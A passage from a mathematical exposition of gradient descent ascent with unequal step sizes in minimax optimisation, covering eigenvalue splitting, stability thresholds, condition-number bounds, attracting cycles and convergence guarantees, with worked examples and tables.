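Jin and colleagues turn this picture into a statement about the eigenvalues of the Jacobian J. Suppose that x has n coordinates, y has m coordinates and B is invertible. Let ν₁, …, νₘ be the eigenvalues of B and μ₁, …, μₙ those of S. Their lemma states that, as τ → ∞, the n + m eigenvalues of J can be numbered so that

- m of them satisfy λ = νⱼ + o(1), and
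- n of them satisfy λ = −μᵢ/τ + o(1/τ).

Here o(1) is an error that tends to zero, and o(1/τ) is one that tends to zero when multiplied by τ. The m fast eigenvalues describe how y approaches or leaves its best response while x is almost still. The n slow eigenvalues describe gradient descent on φ slowed by a factor of τ, where S is the second derivative of φ.

The proof starts from the characteristic polynomial p(λ) = det(λI − J), whose roots are the eigenvalues. It is the determinant of the matrix with block rows

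(λI + A/τ, C/τ) and (−Cᵀ, λI − B).

As τ grows, A/τ and C/τ vanish, and p approaches λⁿ det(λI − B). The roots of this limit are zero, repeated n times, and the eigenvalues of B. Since the roots of a polynomial depend continuously on its coefficients, m eigenvalues of J approach those of B and the other n approach zero. These limits are enough to determine stability for the fast group but not for the slow group, because an eigenvalue can approach zero from either side of the imaginary axis, and the point's stability depends on which side.

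To find the side, substitute λ = θ/τ, which magnifies the region around zero by a factor of τ. Each of the top n rows now contains a factor 1/τ. Taking these factors out gives p(θ/τ) = τ⁻ⁿ q(θ), where q(θ) is the determinant of the matrix with block rows

(θI + A, C) and (−Cᵀ, θI/τ − B).

When τ → ∞, the term θI/τ disappears. What remains is the product of two block triangular matrices, one with block rows

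(θI + A − C B⁻¹ Cᵀ, C) and (0, −B),

and the other with block rows

(I, 0) and (B⁻¹Cᵀ, I).

The top left block of the first matrix is θI + S. The determinant of a block triangular matrix is the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks, so q(θ) approaches det(θI + S) · det(−B). Since det(−B) is a nonzero constant, the roots of the limit are θ = −μᵢ. Dividing these roots by τ gives the slow eigenvalues.

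For finite τ, q has degree n + m, but its limit has degree only n. Jin and colleagues handle this drop in degree with a theorem that Mishael Zedek published in 1965, which shows that n roots of q converge to those of the limit and the other m go to infinity. These m roots belong to the fast group, since θ = τλ grows with τ when λ approaches a nonzero eigenvalue of B.

S appears here for the same reason as in the second derivative of φ. On the slow timescale, y has already responded to the change in x. For a displacement u in x and v in y, the bottom row of the limiting matrix gives −Cᵀu − Bv. Setting this to zero gives v = −B⁻¹Cᵀu, which is the change in the best answer r(x) when x changes by u.

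### How accurate the prediction is

The function f = −x² + 2xy − y²/2 has B = −1 and S = 2, so the lemma predicts eigenvalues near −1 and −2/τ. The exact eigenvalues are the roots of λ² + (1 − 2/τ)λ + 2/τ. The last column of the table gives the number of GDA iterations with η = 1/2 needed to halve the distance to the solution in the long run.

| τ | Exact eigenvalues | Predicted eigenvalues | Iterations to halve the distance |
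|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.25 ± 0.66i | −0.5 and −1 | 10 |
| 10 | −0.4 ± 0.2i | −0.2 and −1 | 3 |
| 20 | −0.130 and −0.770 | −0.1 and −1 | 10 |
| 100 | −0.0209 and −0.959 | −0.02 and −1 | 66 |
| 1,000 | −0.00201 and −0.996 | −0.002 and −1 | 690 |

The prediction is poor at τ = 4, even though GDA already converges there, but it is accurate to within about 4% at τ = 100. For the wrong point of x² + 2xy + y²/2, B, S and every eigenvalue in the table have the opposite sign. At τ = 100 the eigenvalues are about 0.021 and 0.959, so GDA moves away from the origin.

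The eigenvalues of J typically become real when τ is large enough, as those in the table do once τ exceeds about 11.7. B and S are symmetric, so their eigenvalues are real. Complex eigenvalues of J come in conjugate pairs with equal real parts, so after the appropriate scaling both members of a pair would have the same real limit. If neither B nor S has a repeated eigenvalue, no two eigenvalues of J can share a limit, so for large τ they are all real and the rotation stops.

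A large step-size ratio can speed up convergence when x and y interact strongly. For x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2, a shared step size removes at most about half a per cent of the remaining distance per iteration. At τ = 500, the eigenvalues are −0.28 and −0.72, and GDA with η = 1 removes 28% per iteration in the long run.

### What becomes stable and what becomes unstable

The main theorem of Jin and colleagues (their Theorem 28) applies the lemma to all stationary points of a function. Let D(τ) be the set of points that are linearly stable under the GDA flow with ratio τ. These sets can change as τ grows, so the theorem uses two notions of their limit:

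- The lower limit contains each point that is stable for every τ above some threshold. The threshold may differ from point to point.
- The upper limit contains each point that is stable for arbitrarily large values of τ, even if it is unstable for others in between.

The lower limit is the union over τ₀ of the intersection of all D(τ) with τ > τ₀, and the upper limit is the intersection over τ₀ of the union of the same sets. A point that kept switching between stable and unstable as τ grew would be in the upper limit but not the lower one. The point in the four-variable example is stable only for τ between 1/2 and 2, so it is in neither limit.

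The theorem states that, for every twice-differentiable f,

strict local minimax points ⊆ lower limit ⊆ upper limit ⊆ strict local minimax points ∪ stationary points where B is singular.

The inclusion on the left means that GDA is no longer repelled from correct solutions, which was the first problem with a shared step size. At a strict local minimax point, every νⱼ is negative and every μᵢ is positive, so by the lemma all the eigenvalues of J lie in the left half of the complex plane once τ is large enough.

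The inclusion on the right rules out attraction to points that are not local minimax. Suppose that a point is stable for arbitrarily large τ and that B is invertible there. No νⱼ can be positive, because J would then have an eigenvalue close to νⱼ. No νⱼ is zero either, because B is invertible, so B is negative definite. No μᵢ can be negative, because J would then have an eigenvalue close to −μᵢ/τ, which is positive. If S had a zero eigenvalue, with Sw = 0 for some nonzero w, J would send the displacement (w, −B⁻¹Cᵀw) to zero at every τ. J would then have a zero eigenvalue, and the point would not be linearly stable. So S is positive definite, and the point is a strict local minimax point.

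If B and S are both invertible at a wrong point, the lemma shows that at least one eigenvalue of J has positive real part for every sufficiently large τ. The point is then unstable under GDA, and a run from a random start converges to it with probability zero when η is below 1/L.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier result that every fixed ratio fails on some function, because how large the ratio must be can depend on the function.

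### The cases that the theorem leaves out

The crests of sin(x + y) are local minimax points but not strict ones, so the theorem does not classify them as stable. Unequal step sizes still help GDA reach them. At each iteration the sum x + y changes by η(1 − 1/τ)cos(x + y). With a shared step size this change is zero, and x and y drift in opposite directions forever unless they start at a stationary point. With τ > 1, GDA performs gradient ascent on the sine of the sum and, for small η, reaches a crest from almost every start. Which point of the crest it reaches depends on the start, so no single point is linearly stable.

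The exception for singular B is more serious, because wrong points can survive there at every ratio. Take

f(x, y) = x²/2 + xy + y⁴.

When x = 0, y = 0 is the worst choice for the second player, so the origin is not a local minimax point. But B = 0 there, because the second derivative of y⁴ is zero at y = 0, and the eigenvalues of J are the roots of λ² + λ/τ + 1/τ. By the trace and determinant test, both eigenvalues have negative real part for every τ > 0, so the origin attracts GDA no matter how much faster y moves.

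GDA can also be unstable at local minimax points. The origin is a local minimax point of xy, but Hu and Simchi-Levi note that GDA is unstable there for every pair of positive constant step sizes. The lemma does not apply to such points. Chae and colleagues showed that when B is singular, some eigenvalues can shrink like 1/√τ and, to leading order, do so along the imaginary axis.

### The older route through control theory

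Control engineers knew about the splitting long before it appeared in machine learning. Fiez and Ratliff point out that a 1986 textbook by Kokotović, Khalil and O'Reilly, *Singular perturbation methods in control*, contains an equivalent result for general systems. By then the field was already large enough for a survey covering only 1976 to 1982, *Singular Perturbations and Time-Scale Methods in Control Theory*, by Saksena, O'Reilly and Kokotovic.

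A singularly perturbed system is one in which a small parameter multiplies a derivative. The GDA flow takes this form if we measure time in units of τ, so that s = t/τ:

dx/ds = −∂f/∂x,  (1/τ) dy/ds = ∂f/∂y.

If we set 1/τ to zero, the differential equation for y becomes the algebraic equation ∂f/∂y = 0. Near a strict local minimax point its solution is y = r(x), and the equation for x becomes dx/ds = −∂f/∂x(x, r(x)), which is gradient descent on φ. The perturbation is called singular because the number of differential equations drops from n + m to n. By Tikhonov's theorem, the reduced system is a good approximation if y = r(x) attracts the fast motion of y with x held still, which here requires B to be negative definite. The approximation then holds over any fixed span of the slow time s, after a brief initial phase in which y moves to r(x).

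In an electrical circuit or a robot arm, the small parameter is a physical constant, and engineers use the method to simplify their model of a system they cannot change, but in GDA the programmer chooses the parameter.

Fiez and Ratliff prove the eigenvalue result with a change of variables from this literature, which separates the slow motion from the fast motion before they let τ go to infinity. Let u and v be the displacements of x and y from a stationary point. The linear flow is

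du/dt = −(Au + Cv)/τ,  dv/dt = Cᵀu + Bv.

Now replace v by w = v + Lu, where L is a matrix still to be chosen. Substituting v = w − Lu gives

dw/dt = [Cᵀ − BL − L(A − CL)/τ] u + [B − LC/τ] w.

If L makes the first bracket zero, w evolves on its own, without any influence from u. At 1/τ = 0 the condition is Cᵀ = BL, so L = B⁻¹Cᵀ. Because B is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees a solution L close to this one for all sufficiently large τ. The system is then block triangular:

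du/dt = −[(A − CL)u + Cw]/τ,  dw/dt = [B − LC/τ] w.

The eigenvalues of J are therefore those of B − LC/τ and those of −(A − CL)/τ. As τ → ∞, L approaches B⁻¹Cᵀ, the matrix B − LC/τ approaches B, and A − CL approaches S.

To leading order, w is v + B⁻¹Cᵀu, the gap between y and its best answer. At a strict local minimax point this gap closes quickly, and the slow motion then follows the surface w = 0, which control theorists call the slow manifold. The manifold differs slightly from y = r(x) because y lags behind r(x) as x moves. In the example −x² + 2xy − y²/2 at τ = 100, it is the line y = 2.043x instead of y = 2x.

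This approach also gives the size of the error. The next term in L is −B⁻²CᵀS/τ, so the slow matrix A − CL is approximately S + CB⁻²CᵀS/τ. In the example, the slow eigenvalue is about −2/τ − 8/τ². At τ = 100 this is −0.0208, compared with the exact value of −0.0209.

Fiez and Ratliff also observed the two phases in a nonlinear problem. They ran GDA near a strict local minimax point of a function built from polynomials and an exponential, with ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 20. At τ = 1, the stability threshold for that point, the iterates circled it in a closed curve. As the ratio increased, the cycling faded, until the path went almost straight to the line where ∂f/∂y = 0 and followed that line to the solution.

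### What the limit does not provide

An infinite ratio can't be used in practice, since x would never move. Jin and colleagues suggest thinking of the limit as GDA with a ratio that rises very slowly towards infinity during the run, but their theorem concerns the stability of points at fixed ratios and gives no schedule for raising the ratio. Their proof shows that a large enough τ exists for each strict local minimax point, but not how large it must be. Fiez and Ratliff later found a way to compute the threshold.

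The limit also doesn't give a convergence rate, and GDA converges slowly when the ratio is far above the threshold. As τ grows, the fast eigenvalues approach those of B, so the largest stable η approaches 2 divided by the largest |νⱼ|, the usual bound for gradient ascent in y. Raising τ further does not allow a larger η, but the slow eigenvalues keep shrinking like 1/τ. The number of iterations therefore grows in proportion to τ, as it does between τ = 100 and τ = 1,000 in the table. Among the listed ratios, GDA converges fastest at τ = 10.

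Increasing the step size for y while keeping the one for x fixed also raises the ratio, but the bound on η soon prevents further increases. With noisy gradients, larger steps in y also add errors that accumulate in x. For functions that satisfy the PŁ condition in y, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* proves that, once τ is of order κ², larger ratios only worsen the lower bound on the method's error.

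The limit gives no guarantee for runs that start far from a solution. In the same nonlinear problem, Fiez and Ratliff ran GDA from a dense set of starting points, and some runs had not reached any solution after 75,000 iterations. They suggest that such runs may be caught in cycles or crossing flat regions very slowly. The ratio also affected which solution a run reached. From the point (−10, −2), GDA with τ = 1 went to a distant local Nash equilibrium at about (10.6, −9.0). With the larger ratios, it went to the much closer local minimax point at about (−11.0, −11.0).

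## How large the ratio must be near a solution

The lemma of Jin and colleagues guarantees that a large enough ratio makes a strict local minimax point stable, but anyone running GDA has to choose a specific ratio. One line of work computes the exact threshold for a single point from the second derivatives there. Another finds a ratio large enough for every point whose curvatures lie within given bounds.

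### A finite threshold at each point

Fiez and Ratliff's main theorem is that a stationary point where B and S are both invertible is a strict local minimax point if and only if it is linearly stable for every τ above some finite τ*.

In *Local Convergence Analysis of Gradient Descent Ascent with Finite Timescale Separation*, the published version of this work, Fiez and Ratliff (2021) acknowledge that the limiting arguments of Kokotović and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues already implied that a finite threshold exists. But the ratio those arguments give can be arbitrarily large. Fiez and Ratliff add a formula for the smallest τ* that works.

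For any wrong point that attracts GDA at τ = 1, a companion theorem gives a finite τ₀ above which the point is unstable, provided B is invertible there. The 2020 version omits this condition from the theorem's statement, but the proof uses it, and the function x²/2 + xy + y⁴ shows that it is necessary.

Fiez and Ratliff prove instability by constructing a quadratic function V of the displacement that is positive in at least one direction and increases along the linear flow whenever τ > τ₀. If V starts above zero, the displacement therefore cannot shrink to zero.

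The origin of x² + 2xy + y²/2, which attracts GDA for τ below 2, is a simple case. Let u and v be the displacements of x and y, and let w = v + 2u, which is zero where ∂f/∂y is zero. In the slow time s = t/τ, the flow is

du/ds = 2u − 2w,  dw/ds = 4u + (τ − 4)w.

Take V = 2u² + w². The cross terms cancel, and V changes at the rate

dV/ds = 8u² + 2(τ − 4)w².

This is positive for every nonzero displacement when τ > 4, so the origin is unstable at those ratios. It is actually unstable for all τ above 2. Other choices of V give other values of τ₀, and Fiez and Ratliff leave open how to find the exact value in general. For one known point, one can find it numerically by following the eigenvalues of J as τ rises to τ₀.

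### Computing the threshold

Start at a strict local minimax point with a very large ratio, where the point is stable, and lower τ gradually. The eigenvalues of J move continuously, so the point can lose stability only when one of them reaches the imaginary axis. With n variables in x,

det J = det(B) det(−S)/τⁿ,

which is never zero, so no eigenvalue can reach the axis at zero. The eigenvalues that get there first must therefore be a conjugate pair, iω and −iω, and these add up to zero.

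This gives a test. Multiply together all the sums λᵢ + λⱼ of two eigenvalues of J, including the sum of each eigenvalue with itself. The product vanishes whenever a pair reaches the axis. Control theorists call a function of this kind a guard map, and have used such functions since about 1990 to find the range of a parameter over which a system stays stable. For one x and one y, the product is

(2λ₁)(2λ₂)(λ₁ + λ₂) = 4 · det J · trace J,

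so the guard map extends the trace and determinant test to any number of variables.

One can compute the product without knowing the eigenvalues of J, because it equals the determinant of the linear map that sends a symmetric matrix X to JX + XJᵀ. The eigenvalues of that map are the sums λᵢ + λⱼ. Each entry of J is a constant or a constant divided by τ, so multiplying the determinant by a suitable power of τ gives a polynomial in τ.

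Let τ* be the largest positive root of this polynomial. No eigenvalue of J lies on the imaginary axis when τ > τ*, and all of them lie in the left half-plane when τ is very large, so the point is stable for every τ > τ*. At τ* itself, two eigenvalues sum to zero and none has a positive real part, so both lie on the imaginary axis. The point is therefore not linearly stable at τ*, and no smaller threshold would satisfy the theorem. If the polynomial has no positive root, as is the case at strict local Nash equilibria, τ* is zero and the point is stable at every ratio.

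Fiez and Ratliff then use determinant identities to turn the search for roots into an eigenvalue problem for a smaller matrix, Q. To see where Q comes from, write X with blocks P for x, T for y and R for the mixed part. The condition JX + XJᵀ = 0 becomes three equations:

AP + PA + CRᵀ + RCᵀ = 0,

CᵀR + RᵀC + BT + TB = 0,

τ(PC + RB) = AR + CT.

Let Y be the matrix in the last bracket. Because S is positive definite and B is negative definite, the first two equations determine P, R and T once Y is known. The right-hand side of the third equation is then a linear function of Y, and the equation becomes τY = Q(Y). The guard map vanishes at the ratios that are real positive eigenvalues of Q, and τ* is the largest of them, or zero if there are none. If y has m variables, Y has nm entries and Q is an nm × nm matrix. With one x and one y, Q is the number A/B, so the threshold is |a|/|b| when both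 curvatures are negative.

### A four-variable example

Fiez and Ratliff illustrate the theorem with a function of two x variables and two y variables. Up to a constant factor, it is

f = (−x₁² − 2x₁y₁ − y₁²/2) + (x₂²/2 + x₂y₂ − y₂²).

At the origin, B has diagonal entries −1 and −2, and S has diagonal entries 2 and 3/2, so the origin is a strict local minimax point. It is not a local Nash equilibrium, because f curves downward in x₁.

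Apart from a constant and a power of τ, the guard map is

(τ − 2)(2τ + 1)(21τ² − 18τ + 4).

The first factor comes from the eigenvalues of the (x₁, y₁) part, the second from those of the (x₂, y₂) part, and the quadratic from sums of one eigenvalue from each part. The roots, which are the four eigenvalues of Q, are 2, −1/2 and the complex pair 0.43 ± 0.08i. Only 2 is real and positive, so τ* = 2. Because the two parts do not interact, the rule for one x and one y gives the same answer. The first part is stable only for τ > 2, and the second, which has a strict local Nash equilibrium at the origin, is stable at every ratio.

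Fiez and Ratliff also ran GDA on twice this function, with a fixed step size of 0.0005 for x and ratios of 2, 2.5, 3, 5 and 10. At τ = 2, the iterates appeared to circle the origin, though they actually spiral outwards so slowly that their distance from it would take about 350,000 iterations to double. At the larger ratios, GDA converged. The eigenvalues imply that the distance eventually halves every 2,800 iterations at τ = 2.5, every 1,400 at τ = 3, every 460 at τ = 5 and every 450 at τ = 10. The improvement levels off because at high ratios x follows gradient descent on φ almost exactly, and a faster y cannot speed that up.

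### The worst case for given curvature bounds

Computing τ* requires the second derivatives at the solution, which is the point GDA is supposed to find. In *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022) instead ask what ratio is enough given only bounds on the curvature. Let L be an upper bound on the norms of A, B and C at the solution, and let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of −B, so that f curves downward by at least μ in every y direction. The condition number κ = L/μ is large when f is nearly flat in some y direction compared with its steepest curvature.

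For every κ of at least 2, the function

f(x, y) = −μy²/2 + Lxy − Lx²/2

defeats every ratio up to κ. Here a = −L and b = −μ, so GDA converges for small η only if τ > L/μ = κ. At τ = κ both eigenvalues are on the imaginary axis, and GDA spirals outwards at every step size. The function −x² + 2xy − y²/2 is the case L = 2 and μ = 1. The failure does not come from a weak solution, since φ has curvature L(κ − 1) at the origin, which is at least L.

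In the other direction, Li and colleagues proved that GDA with η = 1/(4L) converges to every strict local minimax point from all nearby starting points if τ is at least 2κ. Replacing the 2 with any constant above 1 gives nearly the same result, and a ratio barely above κ still works if η is small enough. So κ is the exact threshold for the whole class of functions with these bounds.

Individual functions can have much lower thresholds. At a strict local Nash equilibrium, τ* is zero, however large κ is. For −x²/8 + 0.6xy − y²/2, whose local minimax point is not a Nash equilibrium, κ = 1 but τ* = 0.25.

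For quadratic functions that satisfy the same bounds everywhere, the result holds from any starting point. It is compatible with the requirement of order κ² in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* because that requirement applies to a wider class of functions and to runs that need not start near a solution.

### Why a ratio above κ is enough

The proof by Li and colleagues rests on a lemma that bounds complex and real eigenvalues of J separately. They derive the bound for complex eigenvalues from determinants of complex matrices, but there is a shorter route. Let λ be an eigenvalue with a nonzero imaginary part, and let u and v be the x and y parts of its eigenvector. Multiply the x rows of the eigenvalue equation by τu* and the y rows by v*, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose:

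−u*Au − u*Cv = τλ|u|²,

v*Cᵀu + v*Bv = λ|v|².

The terms u*Cv and v*Cᵀu are complex conjugates. Comparing the imaginary parts of the two equations therefore gives |v|² = τ|u|². When we add the real parts, the interaction terms cancel, and the sum is

2|v|² Re λ = −u*Au + v*Bv.

The first term on the right is at most L|u|², which equals L|v|²/τ. The second is at most −μ|v|². Hence

Re λ ≤ −(μ − L/τ)/2,

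and this is negative when τ > κ.

The interaction C drops out because |v|² = τ|u|². Once x is rescaled by √τ, a displacement that rotates has x and y components of equal size, however strong the interaction is. The outward push in x and the inward pull in y therefore count equally, as they do in the trace when x and y are each one-dimensional.

A real eigenvalue doesn't rotate, so this argument does not apply to it. Instead, we can solve the y rows for v and substitute the result into the x rows, which gives

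[A − C(B − λI)⁻¹Cᵀ + τλI] u = 0.

At λ = 0 the matrix in brackets is S, which is positive definite. If λ is slightly negative, B − λI is closer to zero than B, so the middle term contributes more upward curvature than it does in S. The whole matrix is then at least S − τ|λ|I. It can send a nonzero u to zero only if τ|λ| is at least the smallest eigenvalue of S. A similar calculation rules out positive eigenvalues when τ > κ. The result is

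λ ≤ −μₓ/τ,

where μₓ is the smaller of L and the smallest eigenvalue of S. The cap at L ensures that B − λI stays negative definite throughout the argument.

So above κ every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

### What a larger ratio costs

Fiez and Ratliff also give a formula for the local convergence rate, but it uses only the eigenvalue that limits the step size, and a different eigenvalue may limit the speed. Take f(x, y) = x²/2 − 50y² with τ = 1. The curvature in y keeps η below 0.02. With η = 0.01, y reaches zero in one step, but x gets only 1% closer to zero per iteration. The formula would give a reduction of about 13% per iteration. A correct rate must use the multiplier with the largest modulus, which often belongs to the slow motion of x.

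The analysis by Li and colleagues includes the slow eigenvalues. Define

κₓ = L/μₓ,

which is large when φ is nearly flat in some x direction. No eigenvalue of J exceeds 2L in modulus, so with η = 1/(4L) the multiplier of a real eigenvalue lies between 1/2 and 1 − 1/(4τκₓ). For complex eigenvalues and τ ≥ 2κ, the modulus of the multiplier is at most 1 − 1/(32κ). Combining the two cases, Li and colleagues show that the distance to the solution after k iterations is at most

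constant × (1 − c/(τκₓ))ᵏ × initial distance,

where c is a fixed number. The constant in front depends on how far the eigenvectors of J are from being perpendicular, so the distance may rise before it falls. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy is at most proportional to τκₓ. This dependence is unavoidable for the class: Li and colleagues give functions on which some starts, as close to the solution as one likes, lose at most a fraction 1/(τκₓ) of their distance per iteration.

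One of these functions is

f(x, y) = −5x² + √11·xy − y²/2.

Here L = 10 and μ = 1, so κ = 10. The best response to x is y = √11·x, which gives φ(x) = x²/2. Therefore S = 1, μₓ = 1 and κₓ = 10. The table uses η = 1/(4L) = 1/40.

| τ | Eigenvalue of J that limits convergence | Iterations to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.32i | does not converge |
| 20 | −0.138 | 200 |
| 200 | −0.00529 | 5,240 |
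| 2,000 | −0.000503 | 55,100 |

The count rises about tenfold from τ = 200 to τ = 2,000, in line with the bound. The rise from 20 to 200 is steeper because the slow eigenvalue at τ = 20 is almost three times its limiting value, μₓ/τ = 0.05. A user who knows κ therefore has good reason to keep τ near 2κ and not add a wide safety margin.

At τ = 2κ, GDA needs on the order of κκₓ iterations. Gradient descent applied directly to φ would need a similar number, because φ can have curvature as large as (κ + 1)L and its condition number can be about κκₓ. GDA achieves this rate without computing the best answer r(x) or the gradient of φ.

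Li and colleagues also tested GDA on random quadratic functions with four variables in x and four in y, using L = 100, μ = 1 and η = 1/(2L). Raising the ratio above 2κ slowed convergence. At 2κ² = 20,000, y climbed for about the first 1,000 iterations while x hardly moved, and only then did GDA begin to reduce φ. With a ratio far below 2κ, GDA converged faster than at 2κ on one function and diverged on another. They saw similar behaviour after adding a non-quadratic term in x. Because 2κ is set by the worst function in the class, it will often be larger than a given function requires.

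The upper bound also covers extragradient with the same step sizes. But the function on which GDA fails to converge at ratios up to κ doesn't establish what ratio extragradient needs, because the second gradient evaluation changes the multipliers. Li and colleagues leave the best ratio for extragradient open.

### What the thresholds leave undecided

The formula for τ* is more useful for checking a solution than for finding one. Even checking is hard when Q is large, and Q has a million rows and a million columns if x and y each have 1,000 variables. Fiez and Ratliff call Q efficiently computable and report that τ* was typically modest in the games they studied, but Q would be too large to write down for a large neural network. They suggest studying how the structure of particular problems, such as the choice of network and objective in a GAN, affects Q and therefore τ*.

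The threshold also varies from one solution to another. In the nonlinear problem that Fiez and Ratliff simulated, one local minimax point is stable only at ratios above 1, while a local Nash equilibrium attracts GDA at every ratio. If a function has finitely many strict local minimax points, any ratio above the largest of their thresholds makes all of them stable. To make the wrong points unstable, the ratio must exceed all of their thresholds too. The largest threshold in either group is unknown until someone has found the points.

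The rule τ ≥ 2κ requires less information, but using it still requires a lower bound on μ at a solution that has not been found. If f is almost flat in one y direction there, μ is close to zero and the required ratio is very large. If f is flat to second order in that direction, κ is infinite and no finite ratio satisfies the rule.

Finally, stability at a point does not show how close GDA has to start. Consider

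f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy − y²/2 − 5,000x⁴.

The last term does not affect the second derivatives at the origin, so τ* is still 2 and the local convergence rate is unchanged. But now φ(x) = x² − 5,000x⁴, and f has two more stationary points, at (0.01, 0.02) and (−0.01, −0.02). A run that starts at either point stays there, so neither is in the region that the origin attracts. Increasing the coefficient of x⁴ moves these points arbitrarily close to the origin without changing τ*.

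Fiez and Ratliff estimate the radius of the attracting region from how quickly the second derivatives change near the solution, and note that this radius can be arbitrarily small. Runs that start further away may also cycle forever, so guaranteeing that they converge requires assumptions about f away from the solution. Fiez et al. (2021), in *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games*, prove such a guarantee for functions that are strongly concave in y or satisfy the PŁ condition in y. They construct a quantity that decreases throughout the run, which rules out cycles.

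## Convergence from a distant starting point

A run that starts far from every solution can circle forever on a path that contains no stationary point. Known convergence guarantees for such runs often require a larger ratio between the two step sizes than the local theory does.

### Cycles that attract GDA

In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent with a small step size cannot cycle, because each step lowers f. GDA lowers f in one variable and raises it in the other, so f itself doesn't measure progress. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, show how little it takes to produce an attracting cycle. They add a small term to the bilinear function xy:

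f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with ε small and positive.

The only stationary point is the origin. With τ = 1 the flow is

dx/dt = −y,  dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³).

The terms −y and x only rotate the point (x, y) around the origin. The squared distance from the origin, s = x² + y², therefore changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). Over one turn of a circle, y² averages s/2 and y⁴ averages 3s²/8, so the average rate of change is about

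ε(s − 3s²/4).

This is positive for s below 4/3 and negative for s above it. Trajectories from inside and outside settle onto a loop of radius about 1.15, which surrounds the origin but has no stationary point on it.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that the loop also traps alternating GDA, extragradient and optimistic gradient descent, with or without gradient noise, if the step sizes are small and shrink at a suitable rate. Extragradient converges to the origin on xy, so a method that converges on a bilinear function can still fail on one that is almost bilinear.

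A larger ratio doesn't help either. For general τ, the two equations of the flow combine into

d²y/dt² − ε(1 − 3y²) dy/dt + y/τ = 0.

This is van der Pol's equation, a classic model of an electrical oscillator. For every positive ε and τ it has exactly one cycle, and every trajectory that starts away from the origin converges to that cycle. No ratio of step sizes could have produced convergence to a local minimax point, because f has none. At the origin B = ε, so f has a local minimum in y there instead of the required maximum. The global solutions are (0, 1) and (0, −1), but they are not stationary, because ∂f/∂x = y there, which is nonzero.

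A cycle can also shut GDA out from a stable point. In another of their examples,

f(x, y) = x(y − 0.45) + h(x) − h(y), where h(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6.

The stationary point near (0.08, 0.41) is linearly stable at τ = 1, but an unstable cycle surrounds it, and runs that start outside this cycle move away to a second, attracting cycle. Hsieh and colleagues call the point the desirable solution. By the definitions used here it is a wrong point, because f curves upward in y there (B is about 0.37). It instead solves the max-min problem, in which y moves first and minimises −f. The example still supports their argument, because with a shared step size the method produces the same iterates for both problems, and most starts never reach the correct solution of the max-min problem.

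When Hsieh and colleagues wrote their paper, it was an open question whether cycles like these occur in GAN training. Their own examples have only two scalar variables, x and y.

### A guarantee when f is strongly concave in y

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020) proved the best-known positive result in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*. They assume that f is strongly concave in y, meaning that f curves downward by at least μ in every y direction at every point. f can have any shape in x. L now bounds the curvature of f in all directions at all points, so κ = L/μ describes the whole function rather than one solution. They also assume that φ is bounded below and that y is confined to a convex set of diameter D. If a step takes y outside this set, GDA moves it back to the nearest point in the set.

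Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025) give a shorter proof in an extended version, *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, and explain why they restrict f in y. For general smooth f with constraints, even deciding whether an approximate local solution exists is NP-hard.

Let Δ be the difference between φ at the start and the minimum of φ. The theorem states that with

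η = 1/L and τ = 16(κ + 1)²,

GDA finds an x where the gradient of φ has length at most ε, and the number of gradient evaluations this takes is at most of order

(κ²LΔ + κL²D²)/ε².

For fixed L, Δ and D, this is order κ²/ε².

### How the proof works

The proof treats GDA as gradient descent on φ with an error in the gradient. The true gradient of φ at x is ∂f/∂x evaluated at (x, r(x)), where r(x) is the y that maximizes f(x, y). GDA uses ∂f/∂x at (x, y) instead, so the error is at most Ld, where d is the distance between y and r(x). Earlier analyses kept d small at every iteration by running many ascent steps in y before each step in x. Lin and colleagues take only one ascent step per iteration. Since y may then be far from r(x) at times, they bound the sum of the errors over the whole run.

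The proof starts by bounding how fast r and the gradient of φ can change. The derivative of r is −B⁻¹Cᵀ, whose norm is at most L/μ, so the best answer moves at most κ times as far as x does. The curvature of φ is therefore at most L + κL, and so at most 2κL.

Let G be the length of the gradient of φ at the current x. Since the step size for x, η/τ, is small compared with 1/(κL), a standard estimate for gradient descent with an inexact gradient gives

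new φ ≤ old φ − (7/16)(η/τ)G² + (9/16)(η/τ)L²d².

So φ falls whenever the tracking error Ld is somewhat smaller than G.

Next comes a bound on d. With x held still, one ascent step multiplies d² by at most 1 − 1/κ. Then x moves, and r(x) moves with it by up to κ times as much. Putting the two effects together, and using the fact that x moves by at most (η/τ)(G + Ld), Lin and colleagues obtain

new d² ≤ (1 − 1/(4κ)) · old d² + 4κ³(η/τ)²G².

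An error in y therefore fades over roughly 4κ iterations. Adding up this inequality over the run gives

sum of d² ≤ 4κD² + 16κ⁴(η/τ)² · (sum of G²).

Finally, insert this into the sum of the descent inequalities. Because ηL = 1, the tracking errors cost at most 9(κ²/τ)² · (η/τ) times the sum of G², plus a fixed amount that comes from the starting error. At τ = 16(κ + 1)², κ²/τ is below 1/16, so the factor 9(κ²/τ)² is below 9/256. The gain from descent has the factor 7/16, or 112/256, and most of it survives. Since φ can fall by at most Δ in total, the average of G² over T iterations is at most of order

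(τLΔ + κL²D²)/T.

Setting this equal to ε² gives the stated number of evaluations.

The same calculation shows where κ² comes from. When x takes a step of length p, the best response y can move by up to κp, and each iteration closes only about 1/κ of the distance between y and that best response. The distance therefore settles at around κ²p. Since p is about G/(τL), the error in the gradient is about (κ²/τ)G. This error is a small fraction of the gradient only if τ is several times κ².

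The prescribed ratio can be much larger than necessary. For −x² + 2xy − y²/2, the full Hessian has norm 3.56, so κ = 3.56 and the formula gives a ratio of about 333, although the solution is stable at every ratio above 2. In experiments on robust logistic regression, Lin and colleagues tried ratios of 10, 100 and 1,000. With the best of these settings, GDA converged faster on all six datasets than a method that maximises over y almost completely before each step in x.

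### Stationarity of φ is weaker than local minimax optimality

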